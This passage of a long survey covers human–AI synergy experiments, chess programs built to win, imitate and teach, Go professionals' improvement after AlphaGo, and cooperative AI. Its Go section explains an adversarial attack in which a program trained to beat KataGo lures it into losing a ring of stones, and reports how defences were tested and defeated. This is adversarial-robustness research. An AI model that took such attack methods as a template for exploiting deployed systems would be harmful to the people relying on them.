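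The range of AI ability that produces synergy shrinks as the overlap grows. With these numbers and an overlap of 0.25, any AI precision up to 2.56 produces synergy. At an overlap of 0.45, the limit falls to 1.55. Once the overlap exceeds one half, a weak AI makes the surveyor worse, so the range has a lower limit too. At 0.67, it runs from 0.68 to 1.10. From 0.75 upwards, there is no synergy.

Correlation neglect can't be the whole explanation. In the model, people always know how accurate the AI is and never learn from experience. The workers judging hotel reviews had been told a false accuracy figure, and they seem to have ignored good advice.

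### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most experiments give people little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that received feedback.

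Feedback mattered most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people using AI scored 0.31 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With both, they scored 0.30 above it, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and the true difference could easily be zero. A wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and people who never learn the outcome cannot find out how often that happens. However, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

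People can also improve during a session, which an average score doesn't show. In the hotel-review task, workers who saw the warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. If the improvement was steady, their average of 69% implies they were scoring about 78% by the last review, above the AI's 73%. There were few workers, so this is only weak evidence that a longer experiment might have had a different result.

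### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the combinations covered by the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The alternative is to divide the task, giving the person and the AI the parts that each does better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments had assigned parts in advance. Their combined results were 0.22 ahead of the better of the person or the AI working alone, but this estimate is far too uncertain to rule out a loss. The 2026 review, which has more evidence, links division of labour both to larger gains over the person alone and to better results against the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as leads for future experiments, because they tested many features separately and the features overlap.

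Creative work may be easier to divide between people and AI. In the 2024 review, people using AI to choose between fixed options scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, while people using it to create something scored 0.19 above. The creative figure is based on 34 results and is not clearly different from zero, but it is clearly better than the figure for decisions. The researchers' explanation is that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a document while the AI fills in the routine parts.

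In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into about nine parts, answer the parts it was confident about and send the rest to people. On the questions the model had been least confident about, this raised accuracy by 25 points for understanding long texts and by 10 points for looking up facts, but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science. It made no difference to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the model divided it into questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The whole test had only 122 questions, so each of these figures comes from a small number. Still, the gardening case shows that a division of labour can fail if whoever divides the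 task, in this experiment the AI, doesn't understand its purpose.

### Conversation instead of advice

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a study in which people could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked first alone and then with one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The paper estimates that accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama.

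Despite the paper's title, these headline gains are measured against the person alone. But the paper's other figures suggest synergy in the stricter sense too, where people working with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama alone got only 39%, so people who improved by 16 points with its help also beat both. People even improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, which they could not have done just by copying it.

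The comparison may still favor the pair, because a person in conversation can question the AI repeatedly, which can sometimes improve its answers without any human insight. Both models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes for a person to catch.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. On average, these people also beat both the AI and people working alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Their gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's correct answers, and were only 21% to 38% of what they would have gained by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. The two experiments used different tasks and AI, so conversation may not be the only reason their results differed.

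Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone. People did better with the AI when their messages took into account what information it was likely to have, but these people were not clearly better when working alone. If this skill can be taught, some of the losses in earlier experiments may be due to inexperience rather than a permanent limit.

### Building AI with different strengths

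These experiments give developers a reason to build AI whose strengths differ from people's, but they also show that the difference helps little without a good way to tell which side is right. In the main test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and members of the public answered the same 952 questions. The model got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the correct side would have scored about 78%. The best method of choosing, which relied on how confident each side was, scored 69.3%. The model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to ask a person.

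The benefits can be large when the AI's evidence is separate from the human's. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient and suspects the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both have examined the patient and suspect the disease based on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

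Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI to predict what people miss, even if this can make the AI less accurate alone. Suppose the surveyor could choose an AI with no overlap and a precision of 0.75, perhaps one that examines satellite images of roofs and ignores recent sales. Its typical error alone would be £76,000, compared with £71,000 for the weaker AI in the table. But the surveyor's typical error would be about £60,000 with this AI, compared with £66,000 with the weaker AI from the table. A developer who judged both systems only on their accuracy alone would reject the one that helps the surveyor more. The stronger AI in the table, working alone, would still be more accurate than the surveyor and this AI together.

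An interface could also separate evidence that is new to the user from evidence the user already has, so that the user doesn't count the same evidence twice. Showing people more of the AI's output is not enough. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had got right. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

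An employer deciding how to use such a system should test people alone, the AI alone and the two together, as Vaccaro recommends in the MIT Sloan article. If the AI alone does best, that may be reason enough to let it do routine work without a person. But where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the employer needs to know how much the AI improves that person's decisions. And in work such as radiology or bail hearings, a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent the rare mistakes that do the most harm.

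## Chess: programs built to win, to imitate and to teach

Chess programs have outplayed the best people for about two decades. But people still play, and they want programs that can serve as opponents, coaches and partners as well as champions. So developers have built some programs designed to win and others designed to play as people do, and researchers have begun teaching people what the winning programs have learned.

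### AlphaZero

The strongest chess programs used to score positions with rules that human experts had written and tuned. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind replaced these rules with a neural network that learned by self-play. Its program, AlphaZero, began by making random moves, with no information about chess except the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move, which is a first guess at what to play, and a number from -1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) that predicts the result. AlphaZero then chooses a move by searching:

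1. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves for both sides. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network predicts the result from there.
3. The program adds this prediction to the running average for each move along the line.
4. It repeats these steps many times, then plays the move it has tried most often.

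The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and this lets the program improve without a human teacher. If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10% but the search spends 40% of its tries on it, training pushes the network's figure towards 40%. The next search then starts from a better guess. Training also pushes the predicted result towards the actual one. Both aims appear in the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

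(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result, v is the predicted result, p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the share of the search's tries that went to each move. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program of the older kind, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. Some critics disputed the conditions of their first match. DeepMind then ran a longer one of 1,000 games, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

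AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet it rediscovered all 12 of the most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its network. AlphaZero's play differed from that of people in other ways, such as more readily giving up pieces early for an advantage that came much later.

### Maia: predicting the human move

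AlphaZero's network can also learn to imitate people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a version called Maia on games from Lichess, a free chess site, to predict the move a person would make. They removed the search because it made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. They trained nine models, for ratings from about 1100 to about 1900, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The average rating on the site was 1525, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75%.

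Maia matched up to 53% of human moves. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41%, and Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, matched at most 46%. A position offers more than 30 legal moves on average, so even Stockfish did far better than chance. It did so because people and engines both look for good moves.

Chess programs usually give amateurs a beatable opponent by limiting how many moves ahead the engine can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 such limits and found that weakening it this way made it lose more often but did not make its mistakes resemble those of human players. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level.

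This makes sense because a depth-limited engine calculates everything for a few moves ahead and nothing after that, while a person of the same strength may overlook a capture on the next move yet know from experience that an attack will succeed ten moves later. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) lists several human biases from earlier research, including a tendency to miss retreats and to prefer captures and checks to quieter moves. Maia also preferred captures and checks, but it avoided retreats no more than Leela did, so it had picked up only some of the habits of the people it copied.

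The nine Maia models had each learned separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it and still better players would find it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. They compared the programs on players in three groups.

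| Share of human moves matched | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, best-matching version | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

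No program could predict close to 100% of human moves, since the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. Maia-2 improved more in consistency than in accuracy. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original models.

Tang and colleagues also let people on Lichess challenge the programs, and randomly assigned challengers to Maia-2 or the original Maia. People asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3% after playing the original. The experiment did not include a weakened Stockfish, so it did not test whether people prefer a human-like opponent to an ordinary engine they can beat.

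The earlier arithmetic on overlapping mistakes implies that an AI that shares people's errors is a poor adviser, but it can help a coach by predicting those errors. Maia predicted even serious blunders better than Leela did. A teaching program could use a strong engine to find the best move and Maia to estimate whether a pupil would miss it.

### From the average player to a particular one

The newest version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* (2026) and was trained on Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. But all three generations of Maia predict what players at a certain level tend to do, and no individual plays quite like that. According to *Matilda*, earlier researchers adapted Maia to particular people and correctly predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their moves, but this took at least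 5,000 games from each person. With about 1,000 games, the unadapted Maia often predicted a person's moves better than the adapted one.

Matching moves may also be the wrong test. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move-matching ignores the natural variety in human decisions. Suppose 60% of players at some level castle in a given position and 40% push a pawn. A program gets its best score by castling every time, which no group of people would do. A program that always picks the most popular move may also play better than the people it imitates, because it never makes a blunder that only one player in ten would make.

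### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players have long studied engines' games for patterns by eye, but they tend to notice the ones they already have words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, without deciding in advance what to look for. They call this set M − H, the machine's knowledge minus human knowledge.

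They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. Inside the network, every position along these lines becomes a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers that mattered most. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights on those numbers, v, that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

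minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list for a position on the chosen line, z⁻ is the list for the matching position on the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping this total small makes the vector sparse by forcing most of the weights to zero. For example, suppose only three numbers describe a position, and they are 3, 1 and 5 on the chosen line and 3, 4 and 2 on the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the third number separates the lines by 5 to 2. Weights that are all zero would also satisfy the condition as printed, so the real calculation must require some gap. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

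Many of the resulting vectors were useless or described familiar ideas, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

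The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, then extracted the main patterns in the numbers each set produced. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept is novel in this sense if it is hard to build from what grandmasters have played. Grandmasters may still know of it but avoid it because it is too difficult to carry out with a clock running.

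An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

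| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Another grandmaster, however, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over pieces but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same theme.

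### What four players can show

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is one observation and scores change by whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be hard to explain by chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

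The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues checked that their chosen examples taught the early version of AlphaZero better than random ones did, but they did not run this check with people. The players may simply have learned to look for strange, quiet moves, which would have helped with almost any puzzle in the set. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. However, the scores may understate what the players had learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test and then rejected it.

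The study therefore supports only the claim that some of the world's best players can get better at finding AlphaZero's moves by looking at a few of its examples. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It doesn't establish how much a typical grandmaster would improve, whether the improvement would last or whether it would help anyone win games.

AlphaZero's best move isn't always the best move for a person trying to win. AlphaZero learned against an opponent as strong as itself and never gets tired. People play against people who make mistakes, so a grandmaster may sensibly complicate a drawn position or choose a slightly worse move that is easier to follow up.

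### When the strongest engine is the wrong partner

The same difficulty arises when a strong program shares a game with a weak player. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this with two team games in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member decides where to move one. The weak member was the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players, who are better than only about 20% of Lichess players.

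The opposing team paired an identical Maia with Leela, which played far above human level. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to compete with Leela as a team's strong member. One added a search to Maia that explored the moves Maia was likely to make. Another looked one move ahead for each side and averaged over which player might make each move. The third was a version of Leela retrained on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

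| Strong member | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Two-move look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia without search | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Draws count as half a win, so a score over 50% beats Leela's team. All three rivals were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, yet their teams beat Leela's. The last row shows that weakness alone did not help. The successful programs used Maia to model how the weak player would move, and combined that model with a strong search or a strong engine. Here, imitating people, or at least a program that imitates them, was part of playing well with them.

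The look-ahead program's success came partly from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, not only from teamwork. Its team scored 62.5% when Hamade and colleagues had it only set traps, and 57.0% when they had it only try to help its partner. A doctor or an engineer working with an AI usually has no weaker opponent to trick, so 57.0% is the better guide to how much compatibility might help elsewhere.

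The benefit also depended on knowing the partner. With models of 23 individual Lichess players in the weak role, a look-ahead program that relied on the general Maia scored a median of 53.3%. With a weakened Stockfish in that role, it lost, scoring 44%. The weakened Stockfish was about as strong as Maia but made different moves, so matching the partner's level was not enough. None of the weak partners was a person, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described a similar instinct. When he plays the brain with a weaker hand, he often picks a worse move that his partner will find easier to handle.

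### Human and computer teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and it ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov attributed the difference to the machines cancelling out his advantage in calculation. This was only one short match, but the result fits the pattern in other work where a tool helps the weaker worker more.

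In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter with any combination of players and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Programs were already stronger than people by then, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg consider this beyond doubt from 2005. So for a few years people could still improve on a machine that would have beaten them. The winners' skill lay less in chess than in using the computers, choosing which lines to examine and comparing different programs' evaluations.

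It is hard to say when that human contribution stopped helping. A fair test would give two sides the same engine and hardware and add a person to only one of them. Freestyle teams differed in hardware, software and prepared openings, so a win for a team with a person in it did not prove that the person had helped. In games lasting a few hours, the human contribution probably shrank to almost nothing during the 2010s, as engines became so strong that hardly anyone could overrule them and be right more often than wrong.

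Correspondence chess may give people their best chance to improve on an engine's play, since players have days for each move and the official rules allow engines. But nearly all games at the top level are now draws, and Silver and colleagues note that perfect play by both sides is believed to lead to a draw. If so, once both sides have engines that rarely lose, the results will hardly ever show whether a person still chooses slightly better moves than the engine.

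## Go: what superhuman programs taught players and how they were beaten

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game became the standard example of a useful move that people would not have chosen. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis calls the move decisive, but that may be too strong, because the professional An Younggil, reviewing the game at the time, praised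 Lee's reply and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame.

AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it improved by self-play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a person playing move 37. A program that only imitated people would therefore almost never have played it. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

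Lee's one win, in the fourth game, gets less attention. His 78th move was unexpected, and AlphaGo answered it badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate didn't drop sharply until move 87, when it was too late to recover.

### Whether professionals improved

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They graded each move with KataGo, a free superhuman program that learned by playing against itself. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. The grade was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the professional's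 gave 52%, the professional scored 97.

The grades hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs appeared. The comparison accounts for differences between players, so the rise doesn't merely reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by how early its sequence of moves departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before in that order and the tenth made the sequence new, the game scored 60 minus 10, or 50. Scores had been gradually falling, because each year's games leave fewer openings untried, but they jumped after AlphaGo.

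Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the improvement adds up to about 18 points over that stretch. New moves improved by about 1.1 points. Before AlphaGo they had been 0.6 points worse than familiar moves, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse.

### New ideas or memorised moves

Professionals might simply have memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

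- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left every recorded sequence. These moves had also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence would have run out. Again they found improvement.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the change, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly shrank.

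These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against players copying shorter sequences. Go players learn standard local sequences, called *joseki*, that they can use in one corner whatever is happening elsewhere. A professional who learned a better corner sequence from a program could play it at move 30 in a position nobody had ever seen. The move might also differ from KataGo's first choice, because the best move was elsewhere or because the player had learned the sequence from another program. Whether using such a sequence at the right moment counts as memory or understanding depends partly on how those terms are defined.

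Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the improvement, or that novelty did. The best evidence that AI caused it is a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers who could use it did. Using KataGo to grade players' moves remains awkward, though, because players who train with such programs will come to agree with them, and moves that match the program's choices get good grades even where the program is wrong.

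### How much the game changed

The change in openings looks smaller when compared with four centuries of play. Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. When Beheim mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, the AI era had added no new cluster of openings. Japanese players had changed the opening far more in the early 1930s.

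This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, since players can keep the same broad openings and handle them better. But it counts against Ke's verdict on human Go. *Hybrid social learning* reports that when researchers replayed three centuries of human games, players' choices agreed more often with those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero as the games became more recent. The agreement rose much faster after 2017, but people had already been moving slowly in roughly the same direction.

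Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied play beyond the opening. They used KataGo to forecast who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network of links, then calculated its largest eigenvalue, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board. By this measure, professionals' positions are more interconnected now than before 2016, and closer to those in programs' games. General improvement can't easily explain this, because among amateurs the measure falls as players get stronger.

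But the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early search programs such as Crazy Stone. These programs are unlikely to have been the main cause, since they needed a head start of four or five stones to beat top professionals. Something else was probably changing professional play before superhuman programs sped up the change.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

By 2022 professionals had been studying with KataGo for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They used a method like AlphaZero's, with two main changes. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. They could run that network as often as they liked but could not look inside it.

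The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It worked mainly when KataGo played without searching ahead, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. So the researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

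The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beats KataGo by building a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo loses so many stones at once that the capture decides the game. It has many chances to rescue the ring but plays elsewhere, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is safe, which amateurs readily learn to judge.

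The attacker did poorly against other superhuman programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its method worked more widely when people used it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to expect to beat anyone. Other people have since used the ring against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs. Players could use the method unaided once they had seen it, but apparently nobody had found the weakness in the years when KataGo was a standard training partner.

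### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the flaw. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of its self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network works outwards from small neighbourhoods, which its developer had suggested might be why it misread large rings.

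Each defence worked well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended programs.

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
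| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from an attacker outside the series | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4% once its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move, and that the attacker that had won 65% won 27% at 65,536 positions. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture.

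Since the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself may never explore far enough to discover its mistakes. If both copies treat a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the error doesn't lose games. The researchers also found that learning to handle one kind of ring did not carry over to the next, even when a person would barely notice the difference. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large and that an attacker's choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

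Blocking a known attack takes little computing, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches for a variety of situations where a program fails, without training an opponent.

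### Average and worst cases

Average performance, which ratings summarize, can be misleading. According to Beheim, no person has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a person rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one in 1,600 games against it. The formula assumes strength lies on a single scale, so anyone who beats a stronger player should also beat a weaker one. But the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

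Suppose a program makes serious mistakes in a type of position that comes up once in 100,000 ordinary games. Its record will look nearly perfect, but an opponent who knows how to bring that position about can win almost every time. Average performance is a reasonable guide to how well a program will read next month's X-rays, because patients don't try to exploit its mistakes. It is much less useful in financial trading, fraud detection or software security, where opponents choose what the program faces and can keep trying until something works.

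Go should have been one of the easier places to avoid this problem, because the program was far better than any person, it trained entirely through competitive play, and an attacker could only place a stone or pass. An attacker has many more options against programs with more open-ended jobs.

### People's blind spots

People have exploitable weaknesses too, and move 37 worked partly because professionals weren't looking for moves like it. Players can also share the same errors. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the great players of the century, criticised a popular reply in the opening, and professionals soon stopped playing it despite its respectable record. No one has tested a person as harshly as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo. An opponent who could play thousands of games against a copy of Lee Sedol that forgot each game would very likely find a way to beat him regularly.

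Real people learn between games, so that comparison would be fair only if the person were frozen like the program. An amateur who loses to a ring can avoid the next one after hearing one explanation, while KataGo trained on ring positions for more than a year and still lost to new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore set a modest standard they call "human robust", under which a program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would not make. None of their defended programs met it.

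The same comparison suggests that a much weaker player could help KataGo. An amateur who watched its games and overruled it only to save an endangered ring would usually be right, and so would improve on a program that beats every professional. But the amateur would have to know about rings, and before 2022 even the professionals who used KataGo every day did not know to look for them.

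## Working with partners: when AI does better by resembling people

Self-play suits chess and Go because these are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A balanced game of this kind has a way of playing that will not lose on average against any opponent. With enough computing, self-play can in principle find it, and an opponent who plays badly only makes winning easier. (KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that real programs can fall well short of this.)

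An AI working with a person loses the guarantee it has in competition, because a partner's mistakes can lower its score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the AI takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The AI takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the person does their part, but when the person chooses wrongly, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

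### Two conventions and a light bulb

A partnership can also fail when neither side makes a mistake. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game and receive a point or less.

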